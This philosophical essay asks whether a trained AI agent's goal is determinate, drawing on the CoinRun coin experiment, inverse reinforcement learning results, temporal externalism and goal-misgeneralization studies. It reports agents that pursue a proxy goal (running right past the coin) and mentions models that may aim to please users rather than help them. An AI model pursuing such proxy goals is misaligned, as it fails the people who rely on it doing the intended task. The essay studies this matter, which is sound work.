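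Suppose the coin agent misjudges a jump and falls into a gap. Its weights made that fall likely, but nobody thinks the agent was aiming for the gap. We call the jump a mistake because we assume the agent was trying to reach something on the other side. Someone who thinks the agent wants the coin can likewise call it a mistake when the agent runs past the coin. A complete list of the agent's dispositions would include both the fall and the run past the coin, but would not mark either as an error.

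Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a version of this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were studying machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the proof works for any agent. They describe an agent with a *reward function* R and a *planner* p. The reward function represents the agent's goals by giving every action in every situation a number. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's skill and biases. A planner and reward function fit an agent with policy π if p(R) = π. The proof assumes that the observer already knows the entire policy and so cannot learn anything more by watching.

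Even then, every reward function fits, because for any R some planner turns it into π. One planner produces π whatever reward function it receives, so it fits even an agent that wants nothing. Another pair combines a reward of 1 for doing what π does, and 0 for anything else, with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This agent wants only to act as it does and never makes a mistake, like the person who computes a strange function perfectly. Negating both the reward and the planner gives an agent that hates everything it does and always picks the worst option.

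Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest account of the agent does not rule out these silly pairs, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits is enough to compute π, so no pair can be much simpler than π. But building the silly pairs out of π takes very little code, so they are among the simplest. (This assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which a sensible pair had a one-character name.) Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that sensible accounts of people are longer. In one experiment, people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for various goods, and a full account of their wants and biases would have to include why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Any sensible account also has a counterpart of about the same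 length in which the person wants the exact opposite and fails to get it to the same degree that they succeed in the sensible account.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. They think people share many of them, because we often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

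They present this as a limit on knowledge, since in their setting the person has a true reward function that the observer cannot work out. Someone who thinks dispositions alone settle an agent's goal can't describe it that way. If the complete list of dispositions fits every goal, and no other facts are relevant, the goal is indeterminate and not merely hard to discover. One way to avoid this result is to look for something inside the network that works like a reward function or a planner, but then the theory is no longer about dispositions alone. Another is to make some degree of rationality part of what it is to have a goal.

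### The goals that make best sense of the behaviour

*Interpretationists* hold that rationality is part of having a goal. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* names Dennett and Davidson as prominent defenders. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and is best explained by beliefs and desires. Its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. The system's internal workings do not directly matter. An interpretation on which the coin agent always picks the worst option makes no sense of the agent's behaviour, so interpretationists would not treat it as a serious rival.

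Some sensible rival interpretations remain, because an interpreter has to assign beliefs and desires together. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker described wanting something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. So when the agent runs past the coin, an interpreter can say that it wants to reach the right-hand end and knows where that is, or that it wants the coin and believes that coins are always at the end. But the coin is in plain view, so on the second interpretation the agent has a false belief that it could correct by looking, and another each time the coin appears somewhere new. An interpreter who tries to minimize unexplained errors will say that the agent wants to go right. The answer would be less clear if the agent slowed down near coins or went slightly out of its way to touch them.

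Language models are harder to interpret. Many of them act only by writing, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this rules out desires, since a person whose whole life took place in text could still want things. They are impressed by coding agents, which break large tasks into smaller ones, run tests and change their plans when something fails. But the user's prompt sets the agent's objective, and small changes in wording can make a model behave very differently. They also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current training methods produce only shallow, prompt-sensitive tendencies.

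They suggest two ways to defend the idea that such a model has goals. Perhaps each session creates a separate agent, so that a model playing chess with you wants to win and has no interest in the poem it wrote for you yesterday. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal behind all of its behaviour, such as pleasing the user. They leave the question open. On the second view, the frozen weights had a single goal before circumstances changed, but on the first they did not. The same outputs could support either view, so interpretationism has not removed the ambiguity.

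Dennett thought that ambiguities like this become rarer as systems become more sophisticated. Petersen illustrates the idea with a machine that makes paperclips. We could say that an ordinary machine "wants" to bend wire, but nobody does, because it fails as soon as someone feeds the wire in badly. Now suppose the machine fetches more wire when it senses it is running out, guards its power supply, experiments with new designs, and eventually learns to coax people into bringing it raw materials. At some point, Petersen thinks, we should say that it literally wants to make paperclips.

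Extra senses can also narrow down what a system is thinking about. If a frog snapped only when infrared sensors fired along with its eyes, "dark moving spot" would no longer explain why it snapped, and we would need at least "dark, warm moving spot". If it also had a good sense of smell, sharp hearing and a memory for what was worth eating, still fewer descriptions would fit. A frog that left for another pond after too many metal balls would more plausibly be thinking about flies than one that kept snapping. Petersen quotes Dennett's claim that in the end a unique interpretation is "practically (but never in principle) dictated".

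Petersen extends this to goals. If a machine gets its reward only from images of paperclips, it may be after the images. If it also needs the feel of wire passing through it and the tinkle of clips landing on the pile, it is more plausibly after paperclips. But in a footnote, Petersen allows that richer connections to the world may only help us identify the content, without making the content itself more definite. This distinction makes little difference to an interpretationist, who holds that the best interpretation gives a state its content. Everyone else needs a further argument to show that if we can find only one good interpretation, there is only one content.

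Extra senses also don't help the interpreter by themselves. If the coin chimed and the agent could hear it, the chime would still come from the right-hand end in every training level. Hearing helps the interpreter only because in other situations the chime and the wall are in different places, and the agent would have to follow one or the other.

### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* study how far an agent's behaviour narrows down its goal, assuming the agent is rational. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an algorithm starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. The inverse problem is to start with the policy and find the reward function.

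Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. Write R for a list of rewards, one for each state the agent can be in. Let P_a be a table of the probabilities of getting from each state to each other state by taking action a, and P_π the same table for the actions that the agent actually chooses. With a discount γ on later rewards, the policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

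(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it keeps acting as it does. The condition therefore means that, in every state, the chosen action leads on average to a state at least as good as any other action would. Many different lists of rewards satisfy this condition, a problem Ng and Russell call *degeneracy*. A list of zeros always satisfies it, because no action is then worse than any other.

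Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate a harmless form of this problem from a serious one. The harmless form, *representational unidentifiability*, arises because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, never changes what a rational agent does in any environment. Amin and Singh also include under it the reward function that is zero everywhere, which no behaviour can rule out. The serious form, *experimental unidentifiability*, arises when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one the observer is watching.

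Their example is an agent in a grid of squares with some walls, which always takes a shortest path to a square called x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is also rewarding but less so, and the agent passes through y whenever this doesn't lengthen the trip. Moving the walls can reveal which is true. If x is now at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, and the agent goes to y, then y must be rewarding.

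Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can redesign the environment at will can find a rational agent's reward function as precisely as desired, apart from its units and zero point. The experimenter first makes the agent choose between pairs of states until only the best state is left, and finds the worst in the same way. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The experimenter adjusts α until the agent is about to switch, which shows where the state lies between worst and best. Few experiments are needed, because each can test many states at once and the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. By contrast, in simulations on a 10-by-10 grid with one square worth 10 points and five worth 1, the best estimate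 from a single maze was off by more than 5 points on some square.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* shows that combining behaviour from several environments can also reduce the ambiguity for agents that deliberately keep some randomness in their choices.

These results support the view that dispositions settle the goal. A frozen network would respond in a definite way to each of Amin and Singh's experiments, whether or not anyone runs them. If it also responded rationally to all of them, only one goal would fit its responses, apart from the choice of units. But the proof assumes perfect rationality, and the coin agent that falls into gaps is not perfectly rational. The proof also takes a list of states as given. If those states record where the character is but not where the coin is, no experiment can distinguish "get the coin" from "reach the right-hand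 end".

The ambiguity left by watching only one environment is not always harmful. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out that we do not need to choose between two reward functions if they recommend the same behaviour wherever we are going to use them. "Coin" and "right end" meet this condition as long as every level is a training level. Skalse and colleagues also list changes to a reward function that do not affect behaviour, including changes to the reward for an event that can't happen. No training level lets the character touch a coin halfway along, so the behaviour in those levels fits a reward function that gives 10 points for doing so, one that gives nothing, and one that imposes a large penalty.

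Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what happens when someone infers a reward function in one environment and uses it in another. They consider three standard models of how an agent acts on its reward, one perfectly rational and two with some randomness. Under all three, if any action in any state has even slightly different effects in the new environment, then some reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well are as far apart as possible in the new one (a distance of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1). This is a worst-case result, so it does not mean that an inferred reward will usually be badly wrong. It also concerns changes in what actions lead to, such as a slippery floor, not moved coins in particular. Still, an observer can't assume that an inferred reward will remain accurate just because the new environment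 is nearly the same as the old one.

Skalse and Abate also ask how wrong the observer can be about the agent's rationality. An observer who assumes that the agent always acts optimally has no margin for error. One who assumes only that the agent picks better actions more often than worse ones can still work out which policies are best for it, as long as the agent's most likely action in each situation is the best one. So random slips do little harm, but systematic mistakes can be much worse, as when an agent wants the coin but runs past it every time.

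### A corridor with five cells

A small example shows how much each observation contributes. A corridor has five cells, with a wall on the right-hand side of cell 5. An agent starts in cell 3 and can move left or right. The three candidate goals are getting the coin, reaching the right-hand end, and touching the wall. Reaching cell 5 means touching the wall. Whatever its goal, the agent moves towards it with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1.

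Before watching, an observer thinks the coin is the likeliest goal, because the designers intended it, and gives it a probability of 60%. "Right end" gets 30% and "touch the wall" gets 10%. Bayes' rule then says how the odds between two goals should change after some behaviour:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the behaviour given one goal ÷ its probability given the other).

In training, the coin is in cell 5, and the agent moves right twice. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 whether the agent wants the coin or the right-hand end. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the odds stay at 2 to 1 in favour of the coin. After a thousand identical runs, the ratio is still 1, because both probabilities have shrunk by the same factor. The observer has learned that the agent is good at this level, but not which goal it has.

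Now the coin is in cell 1, and the agent again moves right twice. If it wants the right-hand end, the probability of this is still 0.81. If it wants the coin, both moves were slips, and the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The odds were 2 to 1 in favour of the coin and are now 81 to 2 in favour of the right-hand end.

| Goal | Before watching | After any number of training runs | After one run with the coin moved |
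|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | 60% | 60% | 1.8% |
| Reach the right-hand end | 30% | 30% | 73.6% |
| Touch the wall | 10% | 10% | 24.5% |

"Right end" is still three times as probable as "touch the wall", as it was at the start. Moving the coin can't change this ratio, because both goals call for the same moves wherever the coin is. To separate them, the observer would have to move the wall, and even then other pairs of goals would still call for the same moves.

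The calculation assumes that an agent that wants the coin usually heads towards it. Suppose that the observer splits the original 60% equally between a sensible coin-seeker and one with a fixed belief that coins are always on the right. The second kind moves right with probability 0.9 wherever the coin is. After the run with the moved coin, the sensible coin-seeker drops to about 0.5%, but the misguided one rises to about 42.6%, the same as "right end". The total probability that the agent wants the coin falls only from 60% to 43%. Moving the coin again won't separate the misguided coin-seeker from "right end", which is a small example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. An observer who wants to rule out the misguided coin-seeker has to give it a low probability beforehand, as an implausible kind of agent.

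Bayes' rule also requires exactly one of the candidates to be true. If there is no fact about whether the agent's goal concerns the wall or the end, then 73.6% and 24.5% are not really probabilities. They only combine how well each description predicts the moves with how much weight the observer gave it beforehand.

### Whether anyone can measure a goal objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard think this kind of dependence on the observer's choices affects every attempt to measure goals. Their main target is a measure from Matt MacDermott and colleagues. Under this measure, a system is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it is maximizing a particular quantity. For example, a mouse in a maze is directed at the cheese if it moves as a cheese-maximizer would.

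They object that "the cheese" could mean this piece of cheese or any cheese, cheese now or cheese later, or just an end to hunger. For any goal we can describe with a list of conditions, there is another goal with one more condition, and they see no general way to tell which of the two a system has. The wall at the end of the corridor is a simple example.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that a measure can confuse having a goal with being in a position to affect it. If the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, a mouse wandering at random does just as well as one trying to reach the hole. MacDermott and colleagues have a rule that no system counts as directed at something it can't affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether the rule covers this case depends on how it is modelled. When two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends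 on what the other will do, and a mouse that walks away may be bluffing. Calculating the best strategies quickly becomes impractical, and without them there is nothing to compare the behaviour with.

Finally, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a second program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They take this to show that goals are not written into the weights in any standard way, because many different settings of the weights can carry out the same task.

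That experiment supports less than Rajcic and Søgaard want it to, because a program's failure to read a network's task from its weights does not show that there is no fact about which task the network learned. They concede that the program may have been the wrong kind. More importantly, the two tasks used different data, so one could presumably find out which task a network had learned by running it on examples of both.

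The broader argument needs a different answer, and the best one comes from Dennett, whose approach they say gives up on objective measurement. Dennett held that we can see what a system believes and wants only by trying to predict it as a rational agent, but that whether the predictions succeed is an objective matter. The corridor example supports this. The observer chose the figure of 0.9, but another might choose 0.6, in which case the run with the moved coin favours "right end" over "coin" by only 2.25 to 1, or 0.99, which gives 9,801 to 1. As long as the observer's model makes an agent more likely to move towards its goal than away from it, the run favours "right end", and the choice of figure affects only how strongly.

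The problem of the extra condition also does not show that an agent has no goal. Even if nothing decides between "right end" and "touch the wall", it can still be a fact that the agent was not after the coin. Rajcic and Søgaard have a good case that no measurement will produce a single, perfectly precise goal, but telling whether a system has the intended goal or a particular proxy does not always require one. They are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

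This reply works best when researchers can list the candidate goals beforehand and agree on what a reasonable pursuit of each would look like. The misguided coin-seeker shows how much the reply depends on that agreement, even in a five-cell corridor. To find out whether a language model wants to help its users or only to please them, researchers would first have to decide when these goals call for different answers and how often a model that sincerely wanted to help would answer wrongly.

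## Whether later events can settle what the goal was

If neither the training history nor the finished network's dispositions single out one goal, one might conclude that the coin agent's goal was indeterminate until deployment. People who conclude this may still disagree about what happens when the coin moves.

### What a moved coin might do

Moving the coin might *reveal* a goal the agent already had, as it does if the network's dispositions settle the goal. On this view, the goal was determinate before the coin moved, and we just didn't know what it was.

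Moving the coin might instead give the agent a new goal from then on. This is most plausible if researchers retrain the agent on the new levels, because retraining changes its weights. On Shea's theory, a frozen network might also acquire a new goal if people kept it running because it reliably reached the far end. But if the agent's goal was indeterminate on the last day of training, acquiring a new goal later would not change that.

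A more surprising claim is that later events settle what the goal *had been*. On this view, if training ends on Monday and the agent runs past a displaced coin on Friday, Friday's events help to make it true that its goal on Monday was to reach the right-hand end. Some philosophers of language defend a similar view about the meanings of words, called *temporal externalism*.

### The islanders and the aeroplanes

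The philosopher Mark Wilson devised the standard example in 1982, and Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, uses it to defend temporal externalism. On a remote island, all the birds fly and nothing else does. The islanders call these creatures "aves". One islander, Edwin, believes that only aves can fly and that all aves are living things. His beliefs about aves fit "bird" and "flying thing" equally well.

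Edwin sees an aeroplane overhead and calls it an ave without hesitation. When he later sees one land and finds that it isn't alive, he concludes that not all aves are alive. But if he had first seen an aeroplane on the ground, he would have said that it was not an ave, and when it took off he would have concluded that things other than aves can fly. Either way, he would think that he had learned something about the world and that the meaning of his word had not changed.

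Jackman thinks we should accept Edwin's account in both cases. "Ave" always meant "flying thing" in the first case and "bird" in the second, although the two stories are identical until the first aeroplane appears.

Wilson also had a real example. Around 1820, naturalists named a zebra found in Kenya "Grant's zebra", and a few years later they named a different-looking zebra from present-day Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They later discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river and gradually merge into each other. If they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have called the whole species "Grant's zebra". Of the two, only the Kenyan zebras have striped feet. So on Jackman's view, a naturalist who said in 1820 that Grant's zebra has striped feet was right, but would have been wrong if later explorers had taken a different route.

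Jackman denies that this involves backwards causation. If someone buys a lottery ticket on Monday and its number comes up on Saturday, that person bought the winning ticket on Monday, but Saturday's draw did nothing to the ticket.

It is still puzzling how seeing his first aeroplane in 1998 could make it true that Edwin already meant "bird" in 1987. Jackman answers that a word's meaning is *settled* at a given time only if it is the same in every possible future. Edwin could therefore have meant "bird" in 1987 even though this was not settled until he acted in 1998. If determinism is true, only one future is possible, so the meaning was settled from the start, although nobody could have discovered it from the way the islanders were using the word.

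So a temporal externalist should say that the coin agent's goal was *unsettled* before deployment, rather than indeterminate, because the goal was already determinate if the right things happened later. Wilson did not draw Jackman's conclusion. He held that the evidence for what a word applies to should be limited to what we can reasonably extrapolate from the community's practice at the time. On his approach, "ave" was indeterminate at first and became more precise when the aeroplanes came. In the agent's case, this corresponds to acquiring a new goal.

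For Jackman, later use affects what people meant earlier only if it develops in a direction that earlier use left open and keeps about as many of the speakers' firmest beliefs as any alternative would. English speakers once used "girl" for boys as well as girls, and we don't think they were mistaken just because the word's use later narrowed. Similarly, if developers retrained the coin agent to collect keys, that would not show that collecting keys had always been its goal.

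### Jessica Brown's objections

Jessica Brown criticized temporal externalism in 2000, and Jackman replies in *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice* (2005). Temporal externalists consider it an advantage of their view that words like "ave" keep a definite meaning over time. Brown says this is an advantage only if the words really have such meanings. "Bald" is vague and "gay" has changed its meaning, so a theory that gave either word one precise and constant meaning would be wrong. Jackman agrees about these words, but points out that speakers in the zebra case, unlike users of "bald" or "gay", think they meant something definite and still mean the same thing.

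Brown's main objection is that we do not treat future usage as relevant to what we mean now. We do defer to living experts, and the philosopher Tyler Burge relied on this when he argued that what a person means depends partly on the community. Brown imagines linguists in 1820 whose well-supported theory of language change predicts that people will one day apply "Grant's zebra" to several different-looking kinds of zebra. If temporal externalism is true, this prediction is evidence against the claim that Grant's zebra has striped feet. But naturalists at the time would surely have taken it only as evidence that the term would change meaning.

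Jackman accepts that they would have reacted like this. But people's beliefs about meaning may not match how they interpret each other. Most of us would deny that future usage affects what we mean, yet when we read something written about Grant's zebra in 1820, we take the name to mean what it means now.

The reason usage changes also matters. "Zipper" began as a brand name and became a general word because the brand was successful, not because anyone learned anything about zippers. People stopped calling whales fish because they discovered that whales have more in common with mammals. If you found out that scientists three years from now will not classify a certain substance as a protein, you would probably conclude that it isn't one. Jackman applies temporal externalism only to changes that people make for reasons like the one they had for reclassifying whales, whereas a linguist's theory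 of language change would predict changes like the one to "zipper".

This defends the view about zebras fairly well, but it makes the view harder to apply to the coin agent. Edwin finds and resolves a conflict among his beliefs, which a frozen agent does not do when it runs past a coin. If developers retrain the agent to prefer coins, they do it because they want coins, not because the agent has discovered anything, so this case is more like the "zipper" example than the whale example.

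A language model may be a better candidate, because it shares its words with people who keep refining them. If developers train a model to avoid "harm", one could argue that its goal depends partly on what people later work out about harm. But Brown also pointed out that what is true of the meanings of words may not be true of the contents of thoughts, and Jackman concedes that this needs a separate argument. The examples are also mostly about words for natural kinds. *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019) argues that the examples give us reason to expect temporal externalism to be true of some of those words, and it would take much more argument to extend that claim to the goals of a game player.

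Another worry is that we cannot know what we mean now if it depends on the future. Jackman replies that Putnam and Burge face the same problem, because we can't learn by introspection what water is made of or how our neighbours use their words. Jackman replies similarly to the complaint that unsettled thoughts cannot explain behaviour, and adds that we can explain why Edwin calls the aeroplane an ave by saying he meant "flying thing".

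This sort of explanation is empty for the coin agent. We would be saying that the agent ran past the coin because its goal was to reach the right-hand end, when its running past the coin is what made that its goal. The lottery player did have the winning ticket on Monday, but knowing that winning tickets win would not have helped anyone choose one. Similarly, knowing that later behavior will settle an agent's goal does not help developers learn the goal before they deploy the agent.

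Later events may not settle the matter completely. *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use* (Jackman, 2020) uses the example of gold. Before modern chemistry, platinum passed the standard tests for gold. If the large South African platinum deposits had come into circulation by then, people might have treated both metals as kinds of gold, just as they treat two different minerals as jade. The philosopher Gary Ebbs argues that the use of a word can always develop in more than one way, however long people have been using it, so use never fully determines what the word applies to. Similarly, moving the coin leaves open whether the goal was "reach the right-hand end" or "touch the wall". Jackman answers that speakers have a practical commitment to making their meanings determinate. This answer doesn't apply to a frozen network, which has no such commitment.

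### Errors that a system can correct

Buckner also looks to the future, but this theory depends on how a system is likely to correct itself, not on what actually happens later. The theory is about systems that predict what they will sense next, compare the prediction with what they do sense, and revise their internal states when the two don't match.

The main example is a small neural network that models learning in the hippocampus, a part of the brain. The network predicts its own incoming signals and has too few internal units to memorize every pattern. It has to separate patterns that lead to different outcomes in order to predict well, and merge those that lead to the same outcome to save space. Its states therefore tend to settle on groups of features that reliably occur together, which for an animal are often natural kinds.

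On Buckner's theory, a state's content in a particular environment is whatever the state is likely to track better there through error correction, if the system revises it at all. When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger at the zoo, she called it a "big kitty". She had never been better at telling cats from tigers, so it is hard to find the completed learning period Dretske required, in which her state had come to mean "cat". Buckner says it already meant "cat", because she would very probably learn to exclude tigers once she discovered her mistake. She was already likely to learn this when she saw the tiger, even if she never saw another one.

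An experiment with ravens shows how researchers might test for such content. Ravens hide food more carefully when a rival can see them, but some researchers thought the birds were only responding to the direction of the rival's gaze. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner taught ravens to find an experimenter's hidden food by watching through a peephole. Later, the ravens hid food next to an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They behaved as they did when a visible rival was watching, though they had no gaze to follow. Buckner concludes that the ravens had all along been representing what others could see.

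Researchers could similarly let the coin agent keep learning in levels with displaced coins and watch how it revises its states, but not while its weights are frozen. Buckner denies this kind of content to a frog that can never learn to stop snapping at pellets, and the same should apply to a frozen network. For instance, an agent in one of Shah and colleagues' experiments keeps following a misleading guide while it collects negative reward. Such systems may still have the simpler kinds of content that Buckner attributes to evolution and basic conditioning. A language model is a borderline case because it can correct itself during a conversation but loses the correction when the conversation ends.

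If the network keeps learning, the result depends on its environment. As long as the coin is always at the end of the level, no failed prediction can teach the network to separate the two. Buckner quotes William James, who doubted that we would distinguish coldness from wetness if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold. The pressure to save space in the training levels would also favour a single state for the coin and the end together. If the coin is elsewhere in some levels, the prediction that it is at the end will sometimes fail, and the network may split that state in two. Buckner allows for such splits when a state is midway between two possible contents.

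This is still a theory of what the agent represents as being in its environment, not of what its goal is. Failed predictions can teach an agent where the coins are, but not whether to go after them. In CoinRun, that depends on the reward, which comes from outside the agent. Buckner deliberately leaves out systems that rely on an outside teacher for the right answer, for much the same reason that Fodor objected to Dretske's teacher. A reward gives the agent less information than a teacher's answer does, but the agent still doesn't get it by checking its own predictions.

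### Accepting indeterminacy

Bergman thinks philosophers are too quick to assume that a theory has failed if it leaves content indeterminate. Millikan and Neander, for example, disagreed about what the frog's state represents, and nobody has found a neutral way to decide whether content should make sense of an animal's behaviour or match what the animal can tell apart. Bergman thinks this is because the frog's state has several contents and each side has chosen one.

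The frog's evolutionary history still rules out some things its state could be about, such as distant helicopters. In Kripke's example of addition and quaddition, by contrast, past use of "plus" alone did not rule out any way of applying the word to new sums.

Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, calls the set of contents that a theory leaves open an *indeterminacy profile*. Bergman also withdraws the earlier comparison with vagueness, because a profile is a definite list, while "tall" has no sharp boundary even between acceptable and unacceptable ways of making it precise. The main argument does not depend on the comparison. Each content in the profile sets its own standard, so a frog that snaps at a pellet is right by one standard and wrong by another.

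The philosopher Hartry Field proposed a different way of handling such cases, which Jackman illustrates with the islanders. A sentence is true if it is true on every admissible interpretation, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Before the aeroplanes came, "Some aves are tasty" was true and "Aves are found only on this island" was false. "All aves lay eggs" was neither, because birds lay eggs and aeroplanes don't.

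The table does the same for the coin agent before the coin moves, assuming the facts leave open exactly two readings of its goal.

| Statement | If the goal is the coin | If the goal is the right-hand end | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every successful training run achieved the agent's goal | True | True | True |
| Falling into a gap would achieve the agent's goal | False | False | False |
| The agent's goal is the coin, or it is the right-hand end | True | True | True |
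| The agent has the goal its designers intended | True | False | Neither |
| Running past a coin to the end would achieve the agent's goal | False | True | Neither |

The third statement is true even though no fact decides which half of it is true. It doesn't mean that the agent has a broader goal that either the coin or the end would satisfy. The statements developers would most like to know about are the ones that are neither true nor false. Someone who thinks that dispositions settle the goal would reject the table's assumption, because on that view an agent that ignores the coin wherever it lies lacks the intended goal.

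Bergman would describe the agent slightly differently from Field. If its goal has both contents, then running past the coin achieves the goal in one respect and fails in another. But it is less plausible that a goal has two contents than that a perception does. A frog's perceptual state can be about both small dark things and flies, because the small dark things around the frog were usually flies. Once the coin moves, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" require different moves, and the agent can make only one of them. Anyone who says it had both goals has to explain why one of them made no difference to what it did. Bergman's 2021 defence of indeterminacy explicitly sets desires aside, so it does not answer this objection.

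### Two copies in different worlds

Suppose researchers make two copies of the finished network and send the copies to different worlds. In one, coins lie all over the levels, and the owners retrain their copy until it collects them. In the other, the owners want fast runs to the far end and leave their copy alone. Did the two copies have the same goal before they were sent out?

The two copies started with the same goal if the training history settles the goal, since both inherit the same history. They also did if dispositions settle it, because the copies would have responded in the same way to every picture. Anyone who thinks deployment can give a network a new goal can say that the copies had the same goal at first, or the same indeterminate one, and have different goals now.

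Temporal externalism has more trouble with a case Jackman considers, in which a community splits in two and each half develops a word in a different but acceptable direction. If both halves could decide what their ancestors meant, the ancestors would have meant two incompatible things. Jackman replies that a linguistic practice does not survive a split as the same practice, so neither half gets to decide, and the ancestors meant nothing determinate by the word. The mere possibility of a split does not make a word's meaning indeterminate, just as the possibility of dividing in two does not stop a person from being the same person tomorrow.

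This works well enough for languages, if such splits are rare. But developers routinely run many copies of a network, so the case Jackman treats as special would be normal for deployed systems. If the researchers had sent out only the first copy, its owners could have said that the original network's goal had been coins all along. Sending out a second copy would make the original's goal indeterminate.

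The temporal externalist could instead treat the copies as separate agents from the moment of copying, each with its own future. Then two identical files with the same history and surroundings could have different goals because they would later be sent to different places. Other externalists also accept that identical systems can differ in content, but they can point to a difference in the systems' histories or surroundings, whereas these files differ only in their futures.

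On Buckner's theory, neither copy has the relevant kind of content if its weights stay frozen. If both can learn, they have the same content while they are in the same environment, because the same revisions are likely for both. Their contents may start to differ when they arrive in different worlds, even before any weights have changed. This assumes that a copy's environment is the world it is in now. If its environment were the world it is about to enter, Buckner's theory would have the same odd result as temporal externalism.

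Bergman can say that the copies began with the same indeterminacy profile and that learning later narrowed it differently in each. In another of Bergman's examples, a frog learns to ignore small dark things that follow the pop of a gun. Bergman thinks the frog's state was about flies or edible things all along and that the frog got better at recognizing them, but admits that the state's content may instead have changed as the frog learned. The copies are a reason to take that possibility seriously wherever learning could have gone either way. If the retrained copy, which now wants coins, had wanted them all along, then its twin had wanted them too, yet the twin still runs to the far end.

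## Experiments with game-playing agents

Much of the argument so far has relied on the coin experiment, but researchers have also tested agents in mazes, with keys and chests, and with misleading guides. Langosco and colleagues first posted their results in 2021, calling the problem "objective robustness failure". They later took the name "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues, who published a second set of examples in 2022. Later experiments build on these two papers, although the papers define the failure differently.

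### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues start from a distinction between *agents* and *devices*, which they take from Laurent Orseau and colleagues. A device follows a fixed rule from what it observes to what it does, while an agent acts so as to obtain some reward. Suppose we have watched a system take a path τ through a new environment. We can work out how probable that path would be if the system were an agent, and how probable if it were a device:

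p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

In the first line, R ranges over the goals an agent might have, and η_agt(R) is the weight we gave each goal before observing the system. The second line does the same for every possible device d. A system has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment but its behaviour still looks aimed at something, meaning that p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ). We can then use Bayes' rule to infer which goal it looks aimed at, as in the five-cell corridor.

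Langosco and colleagues tried the formula on paths they had scripted on a 20-by-20 grid, not on their trained agents. It gave "agent" a probability of 0.9999 for paths that led to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. The formula's weights are hard to choose, and the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so the conclusion that the coin agent was pursuing something rests on watching it play. A trained network is also literally a device, a fixed rule from pictures to moves, so the formula can only show that we predict its path better by treating it as an agent.

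Shah and colleagues define misgeneralization without the formula. They call a system's behaviour *consistent with a goal* in some setting if we can view the behaviour as doing that task well there. A *training goal* is one that fits the behaviour in training, and a *test goal* is one that fits the behaviour in the test. The system has misgeneralized if it is capable of the intended goal in the test setting but its behaviour there fits some other goal. "Capable" provisionally means that a little extra tuning would get the system to do the task well. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to have anything like a desire.

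By this definition, "get the coin" and "go right" were both training goals of the coin agent, but only "go right" was also a test goal. Shah and colleagues accept that one then cannot infer a unique objective from behaviour, because goals are relative to a setting. This is adequate for classifying failures, but it leaves open whether the agent's goal was already one of these rather than the other before the coin moved.

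The line between a wrong goal and incompetence also depends on what we count as a task. In the video game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball almost perfectly. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, a 2025 paper, points out that an agent steering by that paddle will fail to return the ball once the opponent moves differently. This looks like incompetence, but one could also say the agent is skilfully lining up with the other paddle. Shah and colleagues require a "non-trivial" task on which the system does nearly as well as possible, and people may disagree about whether lining up paddles counts as one.

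### The coin and the wall

An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them on its way to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end missed coins less often than that, which suggests that coins still had some influence on its behaviour. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with short-term memory. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so it was probably hitting coins by accident. Coins may have influenced the first agent but not the second. If they did influence the first, "go right" is a good but incomplete summary of its behaviour.

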